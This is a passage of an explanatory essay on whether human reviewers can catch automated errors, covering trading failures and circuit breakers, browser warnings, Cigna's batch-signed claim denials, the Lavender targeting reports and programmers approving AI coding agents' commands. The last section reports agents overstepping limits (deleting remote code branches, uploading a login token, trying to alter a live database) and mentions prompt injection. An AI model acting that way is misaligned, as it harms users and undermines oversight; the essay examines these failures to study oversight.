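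### Unread warnings, long warnings and slow stops

| | Knight Capital | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 8:01 a.m. | 8:56 a.m. |
| Someone sees that something is wrong | about 9:30 | 9:07 |
| Faulty orders stop | about 10:15 | 9:10:30 |
| From warning to recognition | about 89 minutes | about 11 minutes |
| From recognition to stop | about 45 minutes | about 3½ minutes |

Knight's emails failed because it was nobody's job to investigate and act on them. Clearer wording would have made little difference to people who did not open them. Citigroup's pop-up reached the right person before any harm occurred, but the trader needed one prominent comparison between the intended and actual totals, and a button that did not dismiss hundreds of warnings at once. Programmers who approve an AI agent's commands face a similar problem when the prompts are long or frequent.

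The delay in stopping the orders mattered far more at Knight than at Citigroup, because nearly all of Knight's faulty trading took place after senior staff had noticed the growing positions. At Citigroup, the three and a half minutes after the trader spotted the problem were only about a quarter of the time the algorithm spent selling, so even an instant cancellation at 9:07 would have come too late for most of the sales, unless they had sped up sharply towards the end.

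In an earlier incident, in May 2021, Citigroup received no internal warning when a fault caused it to send an exchange about 600 orders a second for one stock. The Prudential Regulation Authority reports that the exchange noticed at 14:27. Citigroup's technology staff got approval from a trading desk and had cancelled the original order by 14:45, by which time the system had generated 1,066,493 child orders. At 600 a second, that many orders would take about half an hour, so the fault had probably been running for about 12 minutes before the exchange noticed.

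The bank's monitoring staff saw nothing because a software bug had disabled the check for duplicate orders, which would also have alerted them. The automatic control and its human backup therefore failed together. A firm that counts monitoring staff as a second line of defence needs to give them information that does not depend on its automatic controls.

### Why regulators want limits before orders leave the firm

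The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, almost two years before Knight's failure. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders before they go out if they appear erroneous or would take the firm past preset financial limits. The SEC reasoned that the speed of automated trading can turn a manageable mistake into an extreme event before anyone contains it.

Knight's unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion, so they grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. If Knight had linked its $2 million account limit to the router, the software could have stopped sending orders after about a second, faster than anyone watching a delayed screen could have stopped them. Knight had reviewed its controls to comply with the rule, but it mainly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

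The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which also became part of UK law, requires firms to have automatic limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages they send. Firms must also disable a trading strategy automatically after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person turns it back on. This last control addresses the kind of repetition that caused Knight's losses.

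The regulation also requires a *kill switch*, which lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. It cannot reverse completed trades. Cancelling outstanding orders once would not have been enough at Knight, because the router would have kept sending new ones, so firms also need a way to shut down the system that produces the orders. Market-wide trading halts, by contrast, pause everyone's trading.

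An automatic limit has to be loose enough to let legitimate orders through. Citigroup's New York desk had a hard block on baskets worth more than $4 billion, and the FCA found that the same block in London would have prevented the incident. The bank added it there eleven days later. But $4 billion is nearly 70 times what the trader meant to sell, and a mistaken $3 billion basket could still pass if the trader dismissed the warnings and no other limit caught it.

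### What remains for people to do

People still set the limits, and although they don't have to do it in seconds, they can still make mistakes. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup traders changed the maximum size in a system for quoting prices about 985 times without the approval that the bank's policy required, because they did not know they needed it. Only 31 of the changes were increases, but even a few could weaken a control that everyone else relied on.

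People also decide what to do with the orders that the software stops. In May 2018, a Citigroup client wanted to move a holding of 3.5 million shares by buying and selling the same number at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its size limit. The monitoring desk saw only the rejected purchase and did not know why it was so large. Staff got around the limit by splitting the purchase into two smaller orders and sending them again. The exchange accepted one of these before the closing auction ended, but staff noticed the rejected sale too late. The unmatched purchase pushed up the share price, and the bank lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

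The European Commission's regulation lets a firm release a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances, after its risk managers have checked it and a designated person has authorised it. Someone other than the trader therefore makes the decision and has time to do so. The regulation also requires traders and independent risk staff to monitor trading as it happens, with alerts within five seconds. Citigroup's 284 alerts arrived almost that quickly, but the monitoring desk did not escalate them. Faster alerts would have helped only if someone with the authority to cancel the order had also understood them.

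More recent reviews suggest that firms now have the basic controls but do not always maintain them well. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found adequate pre-trade limits at all ten firms it examined, though some had not clearly assigned responsibility for them and some compliance staff understood them poorly. *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the FCA warned banks about failures that had led to unintended trading positions and undetected gaps in monitoring.

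Like other reconstructed incidents, these cases leave out the successes, because a trader who reads a warning and clicks "Cancel all" leaves no public record. Firms can record these successes themselves. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, recommends that staff write down why they release an order after a soft block and that a supervisor review their reasons. If firms also recorded the orders that staff cancelled, and later checked which released and cancelled orders were mistakes, they could calculate a catch rate.

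## Trading halts and whether a pause gives people time to think

Knight's staff had to look for the fault while the router kept trading. A *trading halt*, also called a circuit breaker, is an automatic pause in trading triggered by a preset price move. The pause gives people more time before further harm occurs.

### Crashes that end before anyone can react

Some price movements end before a person could respond. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for very short crashes and spikes. They counted a crash when a price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up and fell by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. A spike was the same movement upwards. They found 18,520 such events, about a dozen per trading day. Events lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds were roughly ten times as common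 as those lasting 900 to 1,000.

Research shows that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. In many activities, people need at least about one second to notice a signal and physically react. A trader watching several screens would usually take longer. Anyone supposed to stop one of the shorter crashes would therefore always be too late.

Johnson and colleagues concluded that below about a second, markets enter an all-machine phase with its own behaviour, and developed this argument in the published version, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013). Later work casts doubt on whether machines have to be the cause. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) applied almost the same definition to 100 heavily traded US shares and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 events,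 444 were in American Airlines shares on a single day during a buying frenzy, but the total nearly doubled even without them.

Henrichs and colleagues found that the events tended to occur when few orders were waiting in the market, so even a small trade could move the price a long way. A person who sells at such a moment can set off a crash just as a program can. The cause makes little difference to a supervisor, because only an automatic control can act in time.

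### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 was slow enough for people to watch. A joint report by two US regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traces it to the market in E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's account at length. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

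High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts at first. They began rapidly trading contracts with one another as other traders withdrew, according to Liberty Street Economics (2012), the New York Federal Reserve's blog. This raised trading volume, so the selling algorithm sold faster. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning.

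At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange had designed it to trigger when a chain of orders would otherwise move the E-mini's price by more than six index points, or about half a percent. Traders could still submit, change and cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange completed no trades. It then held an auction to set a reopening price. Prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33, and by 3:08 the E-mini had regained nearly all its losses.

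It is unclear who placed the buy orders that arrived during the pause. Some may have come from people who had been watching prices fall for 13 minutes and had an order ready to send. But five seconds was too short to find out why the market was falling, let alone reprogram and test a trading system. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that high-frequency traders' holdings moved with prices in the same way during the crash as on the previous three days. This suggests their programs had not changed strategy as prices fell, though it does not show what they did in those five seconds.

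The pause may have worked without anyone thinking much. It interrupted the trading that had been driving the algorithm to sell faster, and it let buy orders accumulate so the auction could match them with sell orders at a single price. The market might have been about to recover anyway, and one pause is not enough evidence to rule that out.

Individual shares had no such pause, and many kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell about 9%. A market-wide halt required a 10% fall, and even that would not have triggered one after 2:30 p.m.

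An advisory committee to the two regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but could be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. CME still uses pauses of a few seconds in some circumstances. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* also describes a two-minute pause for US share-index futures that move more than 3.5% within an hour overnight.

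### What the US rules do now

CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that the SEC first responded in June 2010 by approving a five-minute halt for any share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. Exchanges later replaced this with Limit Up/Limit Down, which sets a price band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is normally 5% either way for large companies and 10% for most others, and it is wider for very low-priced shares. Exchanges cannot complete trades outside the band, but they stop trading in the share for five minutes only if the market stays stuck at the band's edge for 15 seconds.

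Regulators also revised the market-wide halts, which they had introduced after the crash of October 1987. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) sets out the current rules. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes, and it stops for another 15 if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt can occur after 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day.

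The original 1988 halts lasted one or two hours. Exchanges halved them in 1996, arguing that better technology let the market handle large imbalances between buyers and sellers more quickly. That is a reason systems might need less time, but it is little help in judging how long an investor needs to reconsider a decision.

### Four halts in March 2020

The current rules had their first real test at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when falls of 7% halted the US market four times in eight trading days. The table gives Eastern times and the index's change from the previous close.

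| Date | Halt began | Day's low | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

Software checked the index once a second. When it had fallen 7%, the system sent a message, and the exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities. CME did not receive these messages automatically, so its staff joined a conference call with the other exchanges and stopped trading in the related futures by hand when they heard the announcement.

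CME staff took about a minute to halt trading manually each time, and roughly 4,400 contracts changed hands during those delays. The call had opened before the index reached the threshold, so the staff were expecting the announcement. They did not have to diagnose anything or decide whether a halt was wise. Even a prepared person may therefore need about a minute to carry out a stop order.

The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Prices fluctuated less after trading resumed, and every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of each halt ending. However, the group consisted of exchanges, the brokerage industry's self-regulator and advisers from trading and investment firms, so it was partly judging its members' own rules. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the market's opening, when prices are usually most volatile, so some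 of the calming would probably have happened anyway.

Studies with comparison groups have more mixed results. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that the March 2020 halts increased volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices immediately after reopening. They also increased trading, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen most. Hedge Fund Alpha's *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* describes a similar trade-off for single-share pauses on the Nasdaq exchange. Researchers compared these pauses with equally extreme price moves from before the pauses existed. Traders submitted more orders and prices became more informative during a pause, but volatility was higher afterwards.

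Traders or their programs therefore do use the time, but these measures cannot distinguish a considered decision from an automatic order. Higher volatility after a halt does not necessarily mean the halt failed, because prices may have to move a long way to reflect what people have learned.

A halt also cannot change the bad news behind a fall in prices. Prices recovered quickly in May 2010 because little had happened to justify the crash, whereas in March 2020 investors had good reason to think companies were worth less. MIT Sloan quotes the economist Hui Chen asking whether it was necessary to pause the market so often during "a major fundamental shock".

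The same question arises in South Korea, where the exchange had halted its main share market at least eight times in 2026 by 29 July, including on two consecutive days, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). An earlier Korea Times report listed the 26 June halt as the fifth that year. Trading stops for 20 minutes once the index has been down more than 8% for over a minute, and a ten-minute auction follows, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026).

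The July halts came amid rising oil prices and doubts about technology companies' spending on AI. Investors who spent 20 minutes thinking about either might still have wanted to sell. The number of halts alone therefore cannot show whether they helped, only that prices can fall steeply again the day after a pause.

### When the threshold itself makes people sell

Traders know the thresholds in advance, so someone who fears being unable to sell during a halt has a reason to sell before it starts. If enough people do this, they push the price towards the threshold and cause the halt. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

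In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) compared a mathematical model of a market with and without a halt rule. With the rule, volatility and trading rose sharply as the price approached the halt threshold, and large falls became more likely. They also found supporting evidence in market data. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares are especially exposed, because a halt would stop them from selling shares if more bad news arrived.

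A simple calculation shows why the rise in volatility matters. If an index moves randomly with no tendency to rise or fall, the chance that it will reach a threshold within the next hour is

P = 2 × [1 − Φ(d ÷ s)],

where d is the distance to the threshold, s is the standard deviation of the index's movement over an hour, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. Suppose the index is one percentage point above the threshold and s is also one point. The chance of a halt is 32%. If fear of the halt doubles s, the chance rises to 62%, even though nothing else has changed.

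In January 2016, a new rule in China stopped trading for 15 minutes when an index of 300 large companies moved 5%, and for the rest of the day when it moved 7%. The market reached both thresholds on 4 January, the rule's first trading day, and again on 7 January, when the whole session lasted less than half an hour. The authorities suspended the rule the next day. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts had failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility.

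The small gap between the thresholds probably made matters worse. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would lock investors in until the next day. Something similar happened in the United States on 27 October 1997, when a fall of about 4.5% stopped trading for 30 minutes. The market reached the second threshold, at about 7%, within 24 minutes of reopening, and closed early. Exchanges concluded that thresholds so low and so close together might have encouraged selling, and raised the thresholds. But both markets might have kept falling without any rule, so neither case shows how much of the selling the thresholds caused.

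The MWCB Working Group saw no magnet effect at the 7% and 13% thresholds in March 2020. It noted that the S&P 500 fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching 13%. On the other three halt days, the index kept falling after the 7% halt. The group took this as a sign that the threshold had not determined where prices settled.

This is weak evidence. The magnet effect concerns how fast people sell before a halt, so price falls after a halt don't test it. The effect can also make a halt more likely without making it certain. On 16 March trading halted one second after the opening, so there was almost no approach to the threshold to study. Only the halt on 18 March followed a long decline during normal trading hours.

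The World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's trade body, studied trading just before the halts, which is a better test. According to an abstract published by John Lothian News, traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading rather than rush to sell. The disagreement with Chen and colleagues is hard to resolve because a market approaches a threshold only when people already have strong reasons to sell, and nobody can rerun the same day without the rule.

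Even if the magnet effect is real, a halt may be worth having. An abstract of an earlier version of the paper by Chen and colleagues, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), says that halts can make investors better or worse off overall, doing more harm when people trade to share risk and more good when they speculate irrationally. A different trigger might also help. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical study, found a weaker magnet effect when volatility set off the halt instead of a particular price.

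### What a pause needs in order to work

Stock markets are unusually easy to pause. Software can detect a fall by comparing an index with the previous day's close, without identifying the cause, and a false alarm delays trading by only a few minutes. A pause is also reasonably safe, because investors who can't sell may lose money but still own their shares and can trade again later.

The market also needs someone with the power to halt all trading. The E-mini pause in 2010 did not stop trading in individual shares, and in 2020 futures kept trading for a minute because CME's halt depended on a phone call. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, a reform proposal by the trading firm Optiver, points out that coordinated halt rules do not cover trading outside normal US hours. For halts within those hours, the data networks that carry the halt messages run tests four times a year, and each exchange must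 take part in at least two.

Missile defence cannot be paused safely. A trading halt stops buyers and sellers together, but commanders who order every battery to hold fire cannot stop an incoming missile. A delay would probably have saved the Tornado in 2003, but it could have killed the Patriot crew if the target had been a real missile. Software could still hold fire automatically when, for example, an object's speed does not match its label, but commanders would have to weigh the friendly aircraft this saved against the real missiles it let through.

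An AI agent is usually easier to stop safely. If an agent sorting email stops halfway through, the rest of the inbox stays as it was. But stopping an agent halfway through moving a database can cause damage, so its developers need to choose points at which it can pause or undo its work. Stopping an agent may also require access to particular machines. Summer Yue could kill her agent's processes only from her computer, and an agent that has started jobs on several companies' servers may need to be stopped on each of them.

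A trigger is harder to set for an AI agent than for a stock market, because no index measures how much harm an agent is about to do. Developers can make an agent pause before it deletes files, spends money or sends a message, but such a rule will interrupt many harmless actions and may miss a series of ordinary-looking steps that together do damage. A halted market reopens when the time is up, without anyone certifying that the new price is right, whereas an agent that has paused for approval waits until a person says yes or no. The extra time protects anyone only if that person uses it to examine the request.

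## What seconds per decision reveal: browser warnings, insurance denials and strike targets

The simplest figure in an activity log is the time a reviewer spent on each decision. A short enough time can rule out careful review. People have applied this reasoning to web users dismissing security warnings, doctors denying insurance claims and intelligence officers approving people as bombing targets.

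### Browser warnings

When a web browser detects a possibly dangerous page, it shows a full-page warning that the user can obey or click through. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how users responded to 25,405,944 of these warnings in Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox, mostly in May and June 2013. The browsers collected the data from users who had agreed to share it, so these were real decisions on people's own computers.

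The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked through, for each of three kinds. Malware warnings concern sites that may install harmful software, phishing warnings concern sites that trick visitors into revealing things like passwords, and SSL warnings mean the browser could not verify a site's identity.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
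| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, so the share of people who turned back is close to a catch rate. That share ranged from 77% to 93%, which is good for untrained people who wanted to reach the page. The SSL figures are harder to interpret because a browser usually cannot tell an attack from a badly configured site. Many SSL warnings are therefore false alarms, and nobody knows how many of the 70.2% led to any harm.

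Akhawe and Felt measured decision times only for Chrome's SSL warnings. Of the people who clicked through, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds of the warning appearing, while 47% of those who turned back did so within 3.5 seconds. An adult reads roughly four words a second, so 1.5 seconds is enough for about six words, even ignoring the time it takes to reach the button. Nearly half of those who clicked through therefore cannot have read the whole warning. People opened the link to a fuller explanation on only 1.6% of warnings.

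People who clicked through a warning quickly may still have decided sensibly. Chrome did not remember earlier choices, so someone who visited a misconfigured site every day saw the same warning each time and could recognise it at a glance. Akhawe and Felt cite earlier work in which a fifth of the thousand most popular SSL sites triggered false warnings, and they accept that clicking through these can be rational. The danger is that people learn to treat every SSL warning as false, including real ones.

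The most common SSL error in Chrome was a certificate from an issuer that the browser did not trust. People clicked through 81.8% of these warnings, and about half the decisions took less than 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates were rarer. People clicked through 57.4% of those warnings, and about half the decisions took less than 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of warning fatigue. That is plausible, but people who correctly recognised a harmless site would also click quickly and often, so we can't tell the two apart from timing alone.

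Long times are even less informative, because the timer keeps running while someone answers the phone. The study has better evidence of attention in choices that varied with the warning's content. Chrome named the specific error on the main page, and click-through rates differed by 24 percentage points between error types. Firefox listed the errors in a second window, where people went ahead 80% to 88% of the time for all the common errors, so few seem to have used that information. But in 21.3% of cases they unticked a box that would have made the exception permanent, which suggests that some were thinking about the risk.

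### Doctors who signed denials in batches

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied through a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna had drawn up a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses for which it considered each one necessary. If a claim matched the list, the software could approve it automatically. If not, it went to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who had to sign the denial.

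On paper, a doctor reviewed every denial at Cigna, but former employees said the doctors signed them in batches without opening patients' files. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

ProPublica attributes the 1.2 seconds to internal company documents covering more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022. It does not show the calculation or explain when timing began. The two figures imply about 100 hours of work for all the doctors combined. The former doctor's recollection implies 0.2 seconds per claim. Both times per claim could be right if some batches took longer, or if the recorded time included loading the next list.

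The number of claims each doctor handled provides a check that doesn't depend on a timer. According to a spreadsheet that ProPublica saw, Dr. Cheryl Dopke denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Those months had 41 weekdays. If Dopke had worked eight hours on every one of them and done nothing else, the average would have been

41 × 8 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 121,000 claims ≈ 9.8 seconds.

A second doctor handled more than 80,000, which by the same reasoning allows less than 15 seconds each. So even if the 1.2-second figure is wrong, these doctors could not have studied most patients' records. This assumes the spreadsheet counted individual denials, as former Cigna doctors said it did. Cigna did not respond to ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

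Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions in a lawsuit over PxDx, the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no alternative. It said medical directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

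Comparing a procedure code with a diagnosis code takes far less reading than a patient's file. A doctor who knew the policy by heart might do it in a second or two. An average of 1.2 seconds is therefore too short for reading the files but just about long enough for a glance at the codes, while 0.2 seconds is too short for either. But the software had already compared the codes, so a doctor who looked only at them might notice a fault in the list but would not learn that a particular patient had a good reason for an unusual test.

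Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test in 2021 because his own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay, in a letter signed by Dopke. When van Terheyden appealed, a different Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records did not show a previous deficiency, although the purpose of the test was to find one. An independent reviewer later decided that the test had been necessary. The second Cigna doctor cited van Terheyden's records, so he or she apparently reviewed the case more closely than a doctor signing denials in batches would, but still reached the wrong answer.

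Nobody has published how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that the chair of a congressional committee wrote to Cigna about the high rate of successful appeals against PxDx decisions. But according to ProPublica, Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Patients with the strongest cases are probably the most likely to appeal, which would make the success rate a poor guide to the denials that weren't appealed. Other patients may have had good cases but paid the bill to avoid the trouble.

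Cigna's doctors did not need to decide within seconds, because the patients had already received their treatment, but slower review would have been expensive. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests on the list. Dr. Alan Muney, who helped create PxDx, said that reviewing each denial by hand would have required many more medical directors. The company also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. An organisation can therefore leave its reviewers almost no time per decision even when the decisions are not urgent.

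### The lawsuit over what counts as a doctor's decision

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified terms in their insurance plans that entitled them to the money. The court let some of them pursue a claim that Cigna had broken its promise to have a medical director decide whether care was necessary.

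Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. The judge disagreed, finding that the plan's plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The court had to accept the patients' allegations as true at that stage, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. But it does mean that a signature alone may not count as a doctor's decision under a plan with this wording.

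Three of the six original plaintiffs could not pursue this claim because Cigna submitted evidence, which they could not rebut, that PxDx had not processed their claims. Patients generally cannot see how an insurer reached its decision, so internal logs are especially important. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

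The case is far from a verdict. One of the three remaining plaintiffs withdrew in August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The two sides reported later that month in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed exchanging arguments until March 2027 over whether the lawsuit can cover other patients as a class action. The trial date was 30 November 2027, and a similar case was under way in Connecticut. If the evidence includes the original timing records, a trial could establish how Cigna measured the 1.2 seconds.

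### Twenty seconds for a target

In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news outlet, published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a system the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers said Lavender rated how likely people were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

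According to the same sources, the military had checked a sample of several hundred targets and knew that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. It sometimes mistakenly flagged men who had the same name as a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described its information systems as tools for analysts, who it said had to examine each target independently to verify that it complied with international law and the military's own rules. By this account, Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The denial concerns what the system was and what the rules required, while the officers described what they did in practice, so analysts may have been required to examine each target independently and still have spent 20 seconds on it.

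The 20-second figure is weaker evidence than Cigna's 1.2 seconds. It comes from people's memories, which are unreliable for short durations, and nobody has published logs that would show how much the time varied between officers or during the war. It may also leave out work by other people, such as those who planned the strike.

If the officers' account is right, though, the length of the review was not the main problem. Twenty seconds is enough to tell whether a voice on a recording is a man's, but checking the target's sex cannot reveal that a man merely shares a militant's name or uses a militant's old phone. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people marked by the system were not militants, and ten of those 100 were women. A reviewer who checked only for sex would catch those ten and miss the other 90, a catch rate of 10%. Spending 40 seconds on the same check would not raise that rate.

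Unlike the Patriot crews in 2003, the officers did not face an incoming missile. One told +972 of handling dozens of targets a day at 20 seconds each. Sixty targets would take 20 minutes, so that officer, at least, seems to have had time for longer reviews. Other duties may have filled the rest of the day, or commanders may have wanted targets faster than careful review would allow.

Daily totals of strikes, whether from Gaza or from the 2026 war with Iran, don't show how long people spent reviewing each target. If 300 targets are struck in a day, one officer may have hurriedly approved them all that morning, or a large staff may have spent months preparing the list before the war. To estimate the average review time per target, an outsider would also need to know how many people reviewed the targets and how long they worked on them.

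### How much careful review an average leaves room for

An average can hide a few careful reviews among many instant ones. Suppose a Cigna doctor spent a full minute on one claim in 60 and signed the rest in 0.2 seconds each. The average would be about 1.2 seconds. Across 300,000 claims, that would be 5,000 careful reviews.

The average does set a limit, however. If a proper review takes at least m seconds, and reviewers spend t seconds per decision on average, then

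share of decisions properly reviewed ≤ t ÷ m.

A larger share would need more time than the reviewers spent in total. The table applies this to the disputed figures, using assumed minimum times.

| Case | Average time | Assumed minimum for a proper review | Largest possible share properly reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna, reported average | 1.2 s | 60 s | 2% |
| Cigna, Dopke's full working days | 9.8 s | 60 s | 16% |
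| Lavender, officers' estimate | 20 s | 300 s | 7% |

These are upper limits, and the true shares could be zero. They also depend on the minimum time assumed for a proper review. If Cigna persuaded a court that a proper review meant comparing two codes, and that this took one second, the formula would no longer rule anything out.

An organisation can measure the minimum time needed to read a file instead of assuming it. It could give experienced reviewers real files, ask each of them a question that they can answer only from the file, and record the fastest correct answers. The average time would be too strict a standard, because a specialist who recognises a familiar case may be both quick and right. A two-line email and a forty-page medical record need separate minimums. If the fastest experienced reviewers needed 40 seconds for a file and someone else took two, the claim that this person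 could not have read it is much harder to dispute.

Even then, the timer has to cover all the time in which the reviewer could have seen the evidence. Someone may read a file in the morning and approve it in one second after lunch. A log of opened documents would record that the file was opened that morning. It would also show when a reviewer kept a request on the screen for ten minutes without opening the file. If the file was not available anywhere else, that reviewer did not read it. But opening a file does not prove that the reviewer read it, since it can sit on the screen while they do something else.

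Logs can misstate the time per decision when reviewers approve decisions in batches. If a doctor looks at a list of 50 claims for ten seconds and signs them together, one program might record 0.2 seconds per claim and another might record ten. The second would overstate the average fiftyfold and make one batch signature look like 50 ten-second reviews. Logs should therefore store when the reviewer opened and signed each batch and how many decisions it contained.

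If a manager responded to these numbers by requiring at least 30 seconds per decision, reviewers under pressure to clear a queue could comply by waiting before they click. The average time would rise whether or not anyone read more, and the organisation could no longer use the timer to identify reviews too fast to be genuine, which is all the timer can show.

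## Programmers approving an AI agent's commands

Anthropic, an AI company, has published a catch rate for people supervising a coding agent, which neither Cigna nor the Israeli military has done for its reviewers. In an experiment with 1,053 testers, 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command that appeared among ordinary requests. Anthropic released the figure in August 2026 to explain why its own agent, Claude Code, would stop asking for most approvals and have software check the commands instead.

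### Why the agent asks

A coding agent is a language model connected to a program called a *harness*, which lets it act on a computer. A programmer asks for something, such as a fix for a failing test, and the model responds with a first step, perhaps reading a file or running a command. The harness carries out the step and returns the result, which the model uses to produce the next step. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times in a session, as Zhong, Liao and colleagues note in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026).

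The agent's commands run with the programmer's privileges, so it can delete or send almost anything the programmer could. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, lists cases from the company's internal log. One agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches of code on a remote server. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a live database. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour, meaning that the agent works on the user's task but goes further than the user would have allowed. Agents can also misjudge what a command will affect, or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file or web page (*prompt injection*).

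The harness can hold an action until the programmer approves it. For a destructive command, this approval step is often the last chance to prevent the harm. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including some that described only a weakness. Of the cases where they could tell whether the user recovered from the harm, 40% involved a permanent loss.

The number of approval prompts depends on the harness and its settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says developers make "dozens or hundreds" of approval decisions every day. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, does most of its work in a *sandbox*, a restricted area of the computer, and asks for approval only when an action has to reach outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's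 internal use in which 720 out of 10,000 actions would have needed a person's approval. At that rate, a session with 500 actions would bring 36 prompts.

Programmers cannot judge some approval prompts, however long they look at them. A request to run "python3 setup.py" seems routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. Zhong and colleagues found that user review contributed to the incident in 105 of their 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports fell into both groups. Like other collections of incidents, these reports do not show how often approval fails.

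### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Anthropic reported in March that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts, and in August that they approved 97%. Anthropic thinks a rate as high as 97% suggests that many people approve by reflex. They may well do so, but the approval rate cannot show it, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

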